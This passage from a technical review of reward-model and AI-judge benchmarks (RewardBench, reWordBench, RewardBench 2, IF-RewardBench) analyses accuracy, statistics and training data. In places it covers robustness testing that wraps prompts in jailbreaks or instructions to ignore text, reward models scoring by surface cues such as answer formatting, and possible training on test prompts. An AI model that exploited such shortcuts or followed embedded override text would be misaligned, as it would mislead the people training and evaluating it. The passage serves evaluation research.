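| ArmoRM | 91.2% | 70.5% | 70.2% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 91.2% | 42.6% | 48.7% |
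| Mistral-7B reward model | 86.9% | 35.1% | 37.5% |
| Prometheus 8x7B | 72.3% | 36.4% | 40.6% |

ArmoRM and Starling-RM-34B each got 125 of the 137 non-adversarial pairs right. Their scores differ only because of the adversarial pairs, where ArmoRM got 225 right and Starling-RM-34B got 136.

The last two columns differ because LLMBar gives each subset equal weight, while RewardBench gives each pair equal weight. Starling-RM-34B did well on GPTOut, which has 15% of the adversarial pairs but a quarter of the weight under LLMBar's rule. Its score is 48.7% under that rule, which is indistinguishable from guessing, but 42.6% when weighted by pair, which is more than two and a half standard errors below 50%. Two "LLMBar adversarial" figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same weights.

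The 50% chance level is also a poor reference point for the section as a whole. A scorer that gets 90% of the non-adversarial pairs right and guesses on the rest will score about 62%. Of the 20 best open models in the June 2024 table, 13 scored less than that. At least one of those 13 was above chance on the adversarial pairs. Tülu 2 70B, a chat model scored through its DPO reward, got 56% of the adversarial pairs right but only 70% of the others, for a Chat Hard score of 60.5%.

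### The rise in scores

Chat Hard scores rose quickly. Starling-RM-7B, a reward model from November 2023, scored 45.6%, and ArmoRM reached 76.8% by June 2024. In October 2024, *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) described two reward models that then held first and seventh place on the leaderboard. The one based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 87.3% on Chat Hard, and the one based on Gemma 2 27B scored 91.4%.

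With an average of 91.4%, the model can't have scored very low on the adversarial pairs. It got 39 of the 456 pairs wrong, and even if all 39 were adversarial, it got 88% of the adversarial pairs right. By March 2025 the best reward models had passed 95% on RewardBench as a whole, so their scores were too close to the maximum to differ by much.

AI judges improved less clearly, partly because their scores depend on how researchers run them. *RevisEval* (2024) reports Chat Hard scores of 80.0% for GPT-4 Turbo and 79.2% for GPT-4o, against the 75.4% and 70.4% that Lambert and colleagues measured. The standard error at this level is about 2 points, so the GPT-4o difference is too large to be sampling noise, but different prompts or model versions could explain it. GPT-4o's score rose to 83.6% when *RevisEval* gave it a reference answer adapted to the responses being compared. Without a reference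 answer, GPT-4o mini scored only 60.1%.

### What produced the rise

Better base models account for some of the differences in Chat Hard scores. Lambert and colleagues compared several chat models of about 7 billion parameters, all trained with DPO on the same preference dataset, UltraFeedback. The model built on Mistral 7B (Zephyr beta) scored 62.7% on Chat Hard, the one built on Llama 2 7B (Tülu 2) scored 56.1%, and the one built on Gemma 7B scored 49.6%. Their earlier instruction tuning also differed, so the 13-point spread is an upper limit on the base model's contribution.

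However, the base model cannot explain most of the later gains. Three reward models on the June 2024 leaderboard used Llama 3 8B and scored 65.1%, 65.8% and 76.8%. The smaller Skywork model, which started from the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, scored 87.3%. Within this family, training data and method changed the score by as much as 22 points. The 27B Skywork model scored about 4 points higher than the 8B one.

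The Skywork training data may explain this. Liu and colleagues cut a pool of about 378,000 preference pairs to 81,973, of which 8,504 come from OffsetBias, a dataset of responses written by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. In each OffsetBias pair, as in an LLMBar adversarial pair, the rejected response comes from a strong model and looks well formed but contains a specific error. The loss described earlier can fall on such pairs only if the reward model rewards something other than polish.

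*OffsetBias* (2024) tests this idea on 160 pairs, each designed to exploit one known bias of AI judges. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 51.2% as released, 66.3% after training on ordinary preference data and 85.0% after the OffsetBias data was added. The gain varied by bias. On the 34 pairs that test a preference for length, ordinary data had already raised the score from 23.5% to 76.5%, and the OffsetBias data raised it to 85.3%. On 24 pairs with an instruction nested inside the text, the model reached only 50.0% with the OffsetBias data. The same researchers designed the training data and the test, so some of the improvement may come from similarities between the two.

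The evidence that OffsetBias helped the Skywork models is indirect, because these figures don't isolate its effect. About 73% of the Skywork training pairs come from Magpie, a group of synthetic datasets in which ArmoRM's scores decided which response was chosen. A reward model that only copied ArmoRM should score about as well as ArmoRM, but the 8B Skywork model scored more than 10 points higher on Chat Hard. The remaining 27% of the data is a plausible source of the difference, and OffsetBias is the part of it most similar to the test. Liu and colleagues also kept only the higher-scoring Magpie pairs, which could have contributed.

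Overlap between training and test prompts is the least flattering explanation. Lambert and colleagues warned that developers might wrongly train on AlpacaEval or MT-Bench data, and Liu and colleagues discuss the overlap between their own training prompts and RewardBench's. For LLMBar, overlap could arise even if developers were careful. Some of its adversarial instructions come from ShareGPT, as do most of the prompts in HelpSteer2, a human-labelled dataset that Liu and colleagues also used. Training on a shared prompt would not reveal a test pair's label, because the responses would differ, but it would show the reward model what a good answer to that prompt looks like, which helps when the wrong response answers a different question.

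### Rewording the test

To check whether high scores depend on the exact test items, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, changed the wording of RewardBench's pairs using 28 transformations, each meant to leave the correct response correct. One pair asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The correct response is "Dolphin and shark." The wrong one is a fuller sentence that lists three animals (sharks, whales and dolphins). Rewording the request as "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea" does not change which response is right.

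The transformations fall into three groups:

- Fixed templates, such as ten quotation marks around the text, spaces around punctuation, or the correct response pasted above the prompt with an instruction to ignore it.
- Natural noise, such as paraphrases by Llama 3 70B, typing errors, and English translated into Spanish and back.
- Changes for one kind of task, such as renamed variables in code or well-known jailbreak prompts around a harmful request.

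Wu and colleagues ran the transformed pairs through seven of the top reward models on RewardBench and three top models that judge by generating text. Accuracy fell for all of them, in many cases to below 50%. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. The reward model with the highest accuracy on the original pairs lost its lead on 18 of the 28 transformations, so the transformations changed the models' ranking as well as their scores.

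In every mathematics pair in RewardBench, the correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and the wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading. A reward model that had learned to prefer the box would score well without checking the arithmetic. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%.

For Chat Hard, the detailed figures concern reward models that Wu and colleagues trained themselves on HelpSteer2. The standard model learned to predict human scores. For the regularised model, they wrote a paraphrase $\tilde{y}$ of each training response $y$ and added a penalty for scoring the two differently:

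$$\left(r(x,y) - s\right)^2 + \alpha\left(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\right)^2$$

Here $s$ is the human score, and they set $\alpha$ to 10.

| Section and model | Original pairs | All transformations | Drop from paraphrase | Drop from other transformations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, standard | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 | 15.9 |
| Chat, regularised | 90.5% | 82.6% | 1.4 | 8.3 |
| Chat Hard, standard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 | 17.1 |
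| Chat Hard, regularised | 66.4% | 57.7% | 6.4 | 8.9 |

The standard model's average of 54.1% on the transformed Chat Hard pairs also hides failure on the adversarial pairs. If the model was as accurate on the non-adversarial pairs as on Chat, the formula above gives about 61% on the adversarial pairs before the changes and about 44% after.

The overall drop is larger than ordinary use would cause, because it includes prompts encoded by shifting every letter along the alphabet and texts with a typing error in 30% of the words. The 6.6-point drop from paraphrasing is closer to what would happen in practice, but part of it may come from damaged labels. In adversarial pairs, the better answer often depends on a few words, which a paraphrase can blur, and Wu and colleagues made only small manual checks of the paraphrases. The regularised model's results support this suspicion, since its training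 cut the paraphrase drop on Chat from 5.0 points to 1.4 but left the drop on Chat Hard almost unchanged.

The drops also don't prove that a model memorised the test, since the standard model had no special exposure to RewardBench and still lost 16.6 points on Chat Hard. Reward models appear to be sensitive to wording in general. Detecting contamination would require comparing prompts that overlap with the training data against prompts that don't. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the reworded pairs are now public and can enter training data, so rewording is only a temporary safeguard.

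The regularised model was less accurate than the standard one on the original Chat Hard pairs, but Wu and colleagues found that it led to better outputs, both in best-of-n sampling with 64 responses and when they trained a policy on the responses it picked. It won up to 59% of comparisons judged by Llama 3 70B Instruct, which was right on about 49% of LLMBar's adversarial pairs, based on Lambert and colleagues' subset scores. These wins can show that the outputs were more appealing, but they are weak evidence that the outputs followed instructions better.

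### What a high Chat Hard score can establish

A scorer with the opposite bias can also get a moderately high score. If it always picked the response with the worse surface quality, it would get the 319 adversarial pairs right and score 70% on Chat Hard even if it got all the other pairs wrong.

One chat model on the leaderboard came close to this pattern. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, scored through its DPO reward, was right on about 212 adversarial pairs, compared with 215 for GPT-4 Turbo, but on only 58% of LLMBar's natural pairs. When choosing between a GPT-4 Turbo answer and an Alpaca 7B answer, it preferred GPT-4 Turbo's 9% of the time. It scored 62.9% on Chat Hard, higher than Claude 3 Opus, but it was unusable as a reward model.

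Results for a larger model in the same series suggest that the formula contributes to this pattern. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scored 57.3% on Chat and 70.2% on Chat Hard. When Lambert and colleagues left out the reference model and ranked responses by the trained policy's probability alone, its Chat score rose by 30.7 points and its Chat Hard score fell by 29.1. Qwen's developers had not clearly documented which reference model they used, so the original scores may also reflect a mismatched reference model.

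The Chat score rules out this explanation for ArmoRM, which scored 96.9% on Chat and 70.5% on the adversarial pairs. The 27B Skywork model's 91.4% is enough to rule it out without the Chat score, because no scorer can reach that figure while failing on either kind of pair. A score that high shows that, on these 456 pairs as worded, the reward model usually prefers a response that answers the question over a better-looking one that doesn't.

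Most of those wrong responses answer a different question or are obviously unhelpful. RewardBench left out Zeng and colleagues' 89 constraint pairs. A reward model could reach 91% on Chat Hard without being able to tell whether a response has 50 words or 60. Scores dropped sharply when Malik and colleagues tested constraints of that kind.

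## 2025: Precise instructions in RewardBench 2

A response can be on topic and still miss an exact requirement, as when a user asks for a summary of at most 50 words and the model writes a good one of 70. Researchers began testing reward models on such requirements in late 2024. They chose constraints that a short program, called a verifier function, can check, so the labels don't depend on the taste of a person or an AI judge. These programs also take little compute to run on thousands of responses, which lets researchers collect mistakes that models make naturally instead of writing wrong answers deliberately.

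### Two earlier tests

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) after finding that RewardBench had become a poor guide to training results. They trained nine versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each with a different reward model, and had visitors to Chatbot Arena compare them. The reward models that scored higher on RewardBench tended to produce models with lower ratings.

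The instruction-following part of PPE takes its prompts from IFEval, an older benchmark of instructions that a program can check. Four models answered each prompt 32 times. Frick and colleagues ran the checks on every response and dropped prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses passed. They aimed for 128 prompts from each model, or 512 in all, and drew five pairs from each prompt, each with one passing and one failing response. They wanted errors that models make on their own, because a reward model has to score responses with those errors in training. When researchers instead make a bad answer by altering a good one, they choose the errors themselves.

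The scorers were right on 54% to 64% of the IFEval pairs. InternLM2-7B-Reward did best with 64%, and Claude 3.5 got 58% with the better of two prompts. A baseline based only on length got 52%, so length barely helps on these pairs. The 27B Skywork reward model, which scored 91.4% on Chat Hard, got 54%, the lowest score apart from that baseline. Five pairs share each prompt, so the standard error is between 1 and 2.2 points, and the Skywork model is slightly above chance at best.

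*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFBench, a set of 444 response pairs. Peng and colleagues paraphrased each instruction to add several constraints. These cover length, format and keywords, as well as softer qualities such as style. GPT-4o wrote eight responses to each instruction. One response in each pair meets every constraint, and the other breaks at least one. Peng and colleagues split the pairs by the number of broken constraints.

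| Scorer | Three or more broken (47 pairs) | Two broken (133) | One broken (264) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model, 27B | 87.2% | 68.4% | 56.1% |
| Skywork reward model, 8B (v0.2) | 78.7% | 69.2% | 59.8% |
| INF-ORM reward model, 70B | 78.7% | 69.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.2% | 59.4% | 51.9% |
| o3-mini | 81.9% | 76.3% | 64.6% |
| RewardAgent (GPT-4o mini writes checking programs) | 78.7% | 69.2% | 78.0% |

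The standard error in the last column is about 3 points, so the scores of the 70B reward model and both GPT-4o models are within two standard errors of chance. All three could distinguish a response that breaks many constraints from one that breaks none, but they mostly missed a single broken constraint.

RewardAgent is Peng and colleagues' own system. It lists the checkable constraints in an instruction, has GPT-4o mini write a Python script for each one, runs the scripts and averages the results. It then adds ArmoRM's score. On the hardest pairs, GPT-4o mini scored 51.9% when it judged the responses directly and ArmoRM scored 59.5%, while the combined system scored 78.0%. Most of the gain came from the scripts. When the researchers replaced them with a direct rating from GPT-4o mini, accuracy on all 444 pairs fell from 75.5% to 60.4%.

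### How RewardBench 2 builds its prompts

Malik and colleagues released RewardBench 2 in June 2025. It has 1,865 prompts in six subsets.

| Subset | Prompts | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | Preferring an answer that is on topic |
| Factuality | 475 | Noticing false statements |
| Safety | 450 | Refusing or complying as appropriate |
| Math | 183 | Preferring the correct solution |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | Noticing whether a response meets an exact constraint |
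| Ties | 102 | Treating equally correct answers alike |

Five of the six subsets use the best-of-four format. The sixth, Ties, has several correct answers per prompt and its own scoring rule. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six subset scores, so the 160 precise-instruction prompts make up 9% of the benchmark but a sixth of the score. Models that led the first RewardBench scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2.

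Malik and colleagues built the Precise Instruction Following subset in five steps:

1. They collected unreleased questions that people had put to chatbots and had agreed to share. They checked the benchmark's prompts against 20 widely used evaluations and found no overlap.
2. They appended one constraint to each question, such as "Answer without the letter u". The constraints come from a second benchmark called IFBench, which is unrelated to Peng and colleagues' pairs. They discarded combinations that made no sense, such as a rule about variable names after a question that has nothing to do with code.
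3. They collected responses from five strong models: Llama 3.1 70B, Tülu 3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.
4. They ran a verifier function on each response and assembled sets of one response that passes and three that fail, all four from the same model.
5. They read every set to make sure that the passing response was not otherwise worse.

An invented prompt shows how the scoring works: "What causes the tides? Answer without the letter u." The verifier function converts a response to lower case and checks it for "u". The scores in the last column come from an imaginary reward model.

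| Response | Verifier function | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tides come from the Moon, which attracts the sea and makes it rise and fall. | Pass | 1.6 |
| Tides come from the Moon's gravity, which pulls the sea towards it. | Fail ("pulls") | 1.9 |
| Tides happen because the Moon attracts the sea. | Fail ("because") | 0.8 |
| The Moon and the Sun both attract the sea, which makes it rise and fall. | Fail ("Sun") | 2.3 |

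The reward model scores the passing response above one of the three failing ones, but it gets no credit because it gives its top score to the last response, which fails. A scorer that ignored the constraint would be right on about 25% of such prompts.

The last response is also the best explanation of the tides, because the Sun does contribute. Malik and colleagues recognized that in such cases it isn't clear in advance whether a poor response that meets the constraint is better than a good one that misses it. They limited the problem by drawing all four responses from one model and removing the harshest constraints, such as one requiring each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet.

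Because one model wrote all four responses to a prompt, a reward model's preference for text from its own base model's family also can't decide the result. Malik and colleagues gave reward models 977 prompts with responses from eight models and found that reward models ranked text from their own base model's family a little higher than other reward models did.

A low score also means something different here than on LLMBar. A scorer that favors polished responses could fall well below chance on LLMBar, but it should score near chance (25%) on this subset because the four responses are about equally polished. The subset mostly measures whether a scorer takes the constraint into account at all.

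### The June 2025 scores

The pairwise column uses the normal model from the first section, and the intervals come from the standard error for 160 prompts.

| Scorer | Best-of-four accuracy | 95% interval | Equivalent pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.3% | 48–63% | 76% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54.4% | 47–62% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 41.9% | 34–50% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.7% | 32–47% | 64% |
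| GPT-4o | 33.1% | 26–40% | 58% |
| Most dedicated reward models | 35–45% | about 7 to 8 points either way | 60–68% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are level. The gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 is 12.5 points with a standard error of about 5.5, so it is probably real, though some of the widest gaps in a long table will be due to chance. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 are too close to rank, and even the 8.8-point gap between Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o is only 1.6 standard errors. GPT-4o is 2.4 standard errors above guessing. All these standard errors are calculated as if the scorers' errors were independent, so they probably overstate the uncertainty.

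Among the reward models, a gap as wide as the one between 35% and 45% is less than two standard errors, so a developer couldn't use this subset to choose between most of them. The results do establish that the group as a whole scores above 25% and far below 100%.

There is another way to read a score of 40%. Suppose that a scorer recognises the correct response on a share $q$ of the prompts and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then

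$$a = q + \frac{1-q}{4}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}$$

At 40% accuracy, $q$ is 0.2, which means that the scorer handles one prompt in five and guesses on the other four. The same scorer would get 60% on pairs, close to the 64% that the normal model gives. At 55% accuracy, $q$ is 0.4.

Either reading puts the reward models close to their results on the earlier tests. The 27B Skywork model scored 54% on PPE's pairs and 56% on the hardest IFBench pairs, and its 40.3% on RewardBench 2 converts to a pairwise score of about 65%. The remaining gap is weak evidence of a real difference, because the conversion is crude and the tests use different constraints. All three scores are far below the 91.4% the model reached on Chat Hard, which is also a pairwise score.

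### The updated table

Malik and colleagues presented the paper at ICLR 2026 with new entries in the score table. The conference website lists it as *RewardEval*. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a small reward model from the same developers as the earlier Skywork models, raised the best score on precise instructions to 66.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.9%, but the gap is too small to show which model is better. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 55.3% to 57.5%, a change of three or four prompts that could reflect a new model version or another run.

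The typical reward model's score stayed about the same. Of the 21 top scorers in the updated table, 15 are reward models, and 10 of those score between 35% and 45% on precise instructions. The other new Skywork models scored 45.6% to 50.0%.

For comparison, *VERA* (October 2026) reprints the 54.4% and 48.8% that Malik and colleagues reported for the two versions of LMUnit, an evaluator from Contextual AI. It averages its own judges' accuracy over four orderings, so that each response occupies each position once, to guard against judges that favour one position.

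### The contrast with Focus

The Focus subset is RewardBench 2's successor to Chat Hard and follows LLMBar's method. Malik and colleagues had a language model slightly rewrite each human question, then used answers to the rewritten question as wrong answers to the original. A request for advice on pruning an apple tree might become a request for advice on planting one. Each prompt has one normal answer and three that are off topic or unresponsive.

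Focus is easier than LLMBar's Neighbor pairs because its right and wrong answers come from the same pool of eight models, and Malik and colleagues applied no filter like LLMBar's. They checked the method by hand but did not check every prompt.

| Scorer | Type | Focus | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | Reward model | 98.4% | 66.3% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Reward model | 95.4% | 37.2% |
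| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Reward model | 93.2% | 40.3% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Reward model | 90.3% | 41.9% |
| LMUnit, Qwen2.5 72B | AI judge | 96.8% | 54.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | AI judge | 92.1% | 54.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | AI judge | 86.2% | 41.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | AI judge | 84.1% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AI judge | 80.5% | 61.9% |

The contrast is clearest for QRM-Gemma-2-27B, a reward model built on Gemma 2 27B, which got about 472 of the 495 Focus prompts right but only about 60 of the 160 precise-instruction prompts. These results correspond to pairwise accuracies of roughly 98% and 62%. The gap is too large to be due to sampling error, and both subsets have the same 25% chance level.

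The most likely explanation is that reward models had learned to recognise whether a response is about the request. That is enough to find the right answer in Focus, because the three wrong responses are about something else. It doesn't help with the precise-instruction prompts, where all four responses are usually on topic and the scorer has to check each one against a single requirement. If this explanation is right, the steep rise in Chat Hard scores between 2023 and 2025 came mostly from better topic matching.

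Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models on two collections of preference data, and the results support the same conclusion. The Tülu collection has about 270,000 pairs of responses, and GPT-4o chose the better response in each. The Skywork collection, less than a third of that size, is the one that includes OffsetBias. The table shows the best reward model from each starting model and collection.

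| Starting model | Focus, Tülu data | Focus, Skywork data | Precise, Tülu data | Precise, Skywork data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, after instruction tuning | 71.3% | 93.7% | 35.6% | 37.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B, after DPO | 72.3% | 89.3% | 33.1% | 39.4% |
| Tülu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 72.5% | 86.3% | 35.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 76.0% | 83.4% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 76.2% | 92.3% | 45.0% | 38.1% |

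Replacing the Tülu data with the Skywork data raised the Focus score in all five comparisons, by 15 points on average. The precise-instruction score rose in three, stayed the same in one and fell in one, for an average gain of one point. Adversarial preference data therefore seems to teach reward models the skill that LLMBar and Chat Hard measure, but not how to check constraints.

Some of the contrast may come from how the wrong answers arose. Those in Focus are deliberately wrong, while those in the precise-instruction prompts are ordinary failures of strong models. Malik and colleagues tested both kinds in the Factuality subset and found that reward models had more trouble with naturally occurring errors than with errors a model made on request. Deliberate errors may leave traces that make them easier to spot. This could inflate the Focus scores, but it doesn't explain why the Skywork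 data helped so much on one subset and so little on the other.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, an AI judge, scores almost 25 points higher than the reward model QRM-Gemma-2-27B on precise instructions but almost 15 points lower on Focus, and both gaps are several standard errors wide. Tied ratings may have lowered the judge's Focus score. LMUnit and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did fairly well on both subsets, so there is no general trade-off between the two skills.

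### Objections to the test

Few users ask for a response that avoids a certain letter, and a reward model could fail at that while respecting the requirements people actually set. However, the questions are real, and only the added constraint is artificial. Peng and colleagues point out that some constraints of this type, such as length limits, matter a lot to users. Their own pairs phrase the constraints as part of the task and include requirements of content and style. Reward models did no better on these pairs when the wrong response broke only one constraint.

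Still, programs can check only certain kinds of requirement. Requirements such as "mention the side effects" and "don't blame the customer" need a reader to check them. A model trained on human preferences might do better or worse on these than on letters and word counts, so its scores on letters and word counts are weak evidence of how well it would judge them.

A more technical objection to the letter constraints is that language models don't have direct access to a word's spelling. They read text as tokens, chunks that often span several letters, so a reward model that scores the response containing "pulls" too highly may be unable to detect the u, whatever weight it would give to the instruction. Peng and colleagues' results support this account, since GPT-4o mini was near chance when it judged by reading alone and right 78% of the time when it could write programs and use ArmoRM's score.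 They built the system because they consider such constraints hard for existing reward models and easy for external tools.

Either way, a policy trained on the scores gets a reward that fails to favour the compliant response, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the scorer can't detect the violation, checking compliance with a program will fix the problem, while more preference data may not. If it detects the violation but gives it little weight, better data should help.

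The new Skywork model's score suggests that data can help a lot even with constraints of this kind. It scored 66.3%, compared with 42.5% for the earlier Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, a gap of more than four standard errors. Neither model writes programs. The cause of the gain is unclear, and developers can also tune later models with a public benchmark in mind. Malik and colleagues suspected that this had happened with the first RewardBench, because its scores tracked RewardBench 2 scores less closely for other developers' models than for their own.

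It is fair to criticize the subset for having only 160 prompts. Malik and colleagues read every example to confirm that meeting the constraint hadn't damaged the response, which limits how many a team can produce. They also weighted the six subsets equally, so this one counts as much toward the overall score as Focus, which has three times as many prompts. With PPE's 2,560 pairs and IFBench's 444, the general finding is better supported than it would be by the 160 prompts alone, but the ranking within RewardBench 2 is no more precise.

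Researchers who develop methods on RewardBench 2 can end up testing on even fewer prompts. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) sets aside 100 prompts from each subset for development, which leaves 60 precise-instruction prompts for testing. At an accuracy of 40%, the standard error is then 6.3 points and the 95% interval is about 28% to 52%. A new method would have to beat an older one by some 18 points for the difference to reach two standard errors, unless the researchers compared the methods prompt by prompt.

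## 2026: Ranking many responses against a list of constraints

IF-RewardBench, which Wen and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, tests whether a scorer can rank a whole group of responses. It has 842 instructions and 6,011 responses from 16 language models, with a label for whether each response meets each constraint. Some of the constraints need a reader to check them. The precise-instruction prompts in RewardBench 2 test only whether a scorer picks the best response, on constraints that a program can check.

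### How the benchmark records preferences

The instructions came from 14 existing instruction-following benchmarks (538 instructions), real chatbot use (204), and a language model that added constraints to simple requests (100).

| Type | Instructions | Constraints per instruction | Where the requirements stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 393 | 5.5 | In the user's message |
| Multi-turn | 202 | 4.5 | In earlier messages as well |
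| System prompt | 247 | 5.9 | Partly in a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator writes before the conversation starts |

A language model drafted a constraint checklist for each instruction, and annotators corrected it. A single model then wrote all eight responses to the instruction, as in RewardBench 2 and in training. For most instructions, two people independently judged every response against every constraint. They agreed on 92% of labels, and a third person resolved the disagreements. Where the source benchmark came with checking scripts, the researchers used those instead of human judgments.

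Wen and colleagues record a preference between two responses only if one does at least as well on every constraint and better on at least one. Suppose a restaurant asks for a reply to a complaint, in under 60 words, in a formal tone and with an offer of a refund. This table shows three invented replies.

| Response | Under 60 words | Formal tone | Offers a refund | Share met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
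| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3/3 |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | 2/3 |
| C | No | Yes | No | 1/3 |

A beats both B and C, but IF-RewardBench would record no preference between B and C, because C has the formal tone that B lacks. B meets more constraints, but C might still be the better reply if tone mattered most to the restaurant. A reward has to order the two somehow, and the benchmark doesn't test whether a scorer does so sensibly. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares nine existing datasets and finds that only IF-RewardBench has written criteria, several responses per prompt and a label for each response and criterion, but it lacks the weights that a training reward uses.

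Now suppose that a judge misses B's informal tone. It scores the replies 3/3, 3/3 and 1/3, so it gets one recorded preference right and ties on the other. When only the judge's scores contain ties, the tie-adjusted Kendall correlation is

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D)(C + D + T)}}$$

with $C$ and $D$ as before and $T$ for the number of tied pairs. Here it equals $1/\sqrt{1 \times 2}$, or 0.71. The judge got eight of nine labels right and still lost almost a third of the possible score.

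Annotators then reviewed every candidate preference and kept 71%. They removed pairs in which both responses broke the same constraint to different degrees, and pairs in which the losing response was better written. This left 9,145 preferences, or about 11 per instruction. Each instruction has seven responses on average, which form 21 pairs, so about half the pairs have a recorded order. The preferred response is longer in 49% of cases. A scorer that relies only on length or polish should therefore score near zero.

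### The two tasks

In the checklist task, a judge receives the instruction, one response, the corrected checklist and a prompt to be as strict as possible. It marks each constraint as met or not met, and the response's score is the share marked as met. The researchers then rank the responses by score and compare this ranking with the recorded preferences.

The whole-response task has no checklist. A reward model scores each response. An AI judge compares every pair of responses, in random order, and the researchers convert its verdicts into Elo ratings, as used in chess. Reward models take part only in this task because they aren't built to answer questions about single constraints.

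Only the checklist task has a human reference score, a Kendall correlation of 0.755 from people who did the same marking but had not worked on the dataset. Judges that can reason at length did so, because turning reasoning off lowered the scores of both models Wen and colleagues tried it on.

### Missed violations

The best AI judge on the checklist task, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 0.609. GLM-4.6, an open model from Zhipu AI, the company that paid for the benchmark's annotation, reached 0.422. By the conversion given earlier, people put about 88% of the recorded pairs in the right order, Gemini 3 Pro about 80% and GLM-4.6 about 71%.

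| Judge | Kendall correlation | F1, met constraints | F1, violated constraints | Violations caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.755 | 0.923 | 0.744 | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.609 | 0.909 | 0.681 | 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.525 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 54% |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 43% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.285 | 0.853 | 0.336 | 24% |

F1 combines how often the judge is right when it gives a label and how many of the cases that deserve the label it finds. A score of 1 is perfect. The high F1 scores that every judge in the table gets on met constraints are almost uninformative, because the responses meet 74.6% of their constraints. A judge that marked every constraint as met would score about 0.85 on met constraints and 0 on violated ones. Qwen3 32B's score of 0.853 on met constraints is no better than that.

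The two F1 scores together give a rough idea of how many violations each judge catches. Let $x$ be the share of all labels that the judge correctly marks as met and $y$ the share that it correctly marks as violated. Then

$$F_{\text{met}} = \frac{2x}{1 + x - y}, \qquad F_{\text{violated}} = \frac{2y}{1 + y - x}$$

For Gemini 3 Pro, this gives $x = 0.71$ and $y = 0.15$. Violations make up 25.4% of the labels, so it catches about 60% of them. The estimates are rough because Wen and colleagues averaged F1 scores across instructions, whereas the formula pools all labels. By the same calculation, people and all four judges recognise between 92% and 95% of the met constraints and differ mainly in how many violations they miss.

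A newer test suggests why judges miss them. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced RuVerBench, in which a judge decides whether a research report or a coding agent's log satisfies one written criterion. The researchers read the wrong verdicts of leading models and found that judges often accepted partial compliance as full compliance or added demands that the criterion didn't contain. In one example, a hidden system prompt forbade the assistant from revealing secrets or mentioning the rule itself. The assistant refused to hand over a key but named the rule in its refusal. The judge was asked only whether the assistant had avoided disclosing the system prompt, and it answered yes because the assistant had refused.

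Telling a judge to be stricter does not reliably make it more accurate. On a fifth of RuVerBench, a strict prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on coding logs by 11.8 points but lowered that of Kimi K2.6, a stronger model, by 9.2 points. The judges tested on IF-RewardBench missed violations even though their prompt was already strict.

Wen and colleagues had each judge mark the whole checklist in one pass because earlier work had found this cheaper, and better for models that reason at length. Doing so may have lowered accuracy somewhat. *RubricEval* (2026), a test with 3,486 judgements of single criteria in instruction following, reports that judging one criterion at a time works better than judging the full list. On RuVerBench, putting four or five criteria into one call lowered every tested model's score on coding logs (about 49,000 tokens on average), often by more than 10 points, but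 made little difference on research reports (about 7,000 tokens). IF-RewardBench's responses average about 1,260 characters, so the loss there is probably small.

### The same judges without a checklist

Every AI judge that Wen and colleagues tested on both tasks had a lower average score without the checklist. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 0.572 to 0.513 and GLM-4.6 fell from 0.422 to 0.270. The size of the drop depends on where the requirements appear. Each cell below gives two Kendall correlations, first when the judge has the checklist and then when it doesn't.

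| Judge | Single-turn | Multi-turn | System prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.561 / 0.589 | 0.599 / 0.460 | 0.555 / 0.489 | 0.572 / 0.513 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.523 / 0.521 | 0.510 / 0.438 | 0.523 / 0.410 | 0.519 / 0.456 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.359 / 0.397 | 0.412 / 0.257 | 0.415 / 0.208 | 0.395 / 0.288 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.429 / 0.359 | 0.428 / 0.263 | 0.409 / 0.189 | 0.422 / 0.270 |
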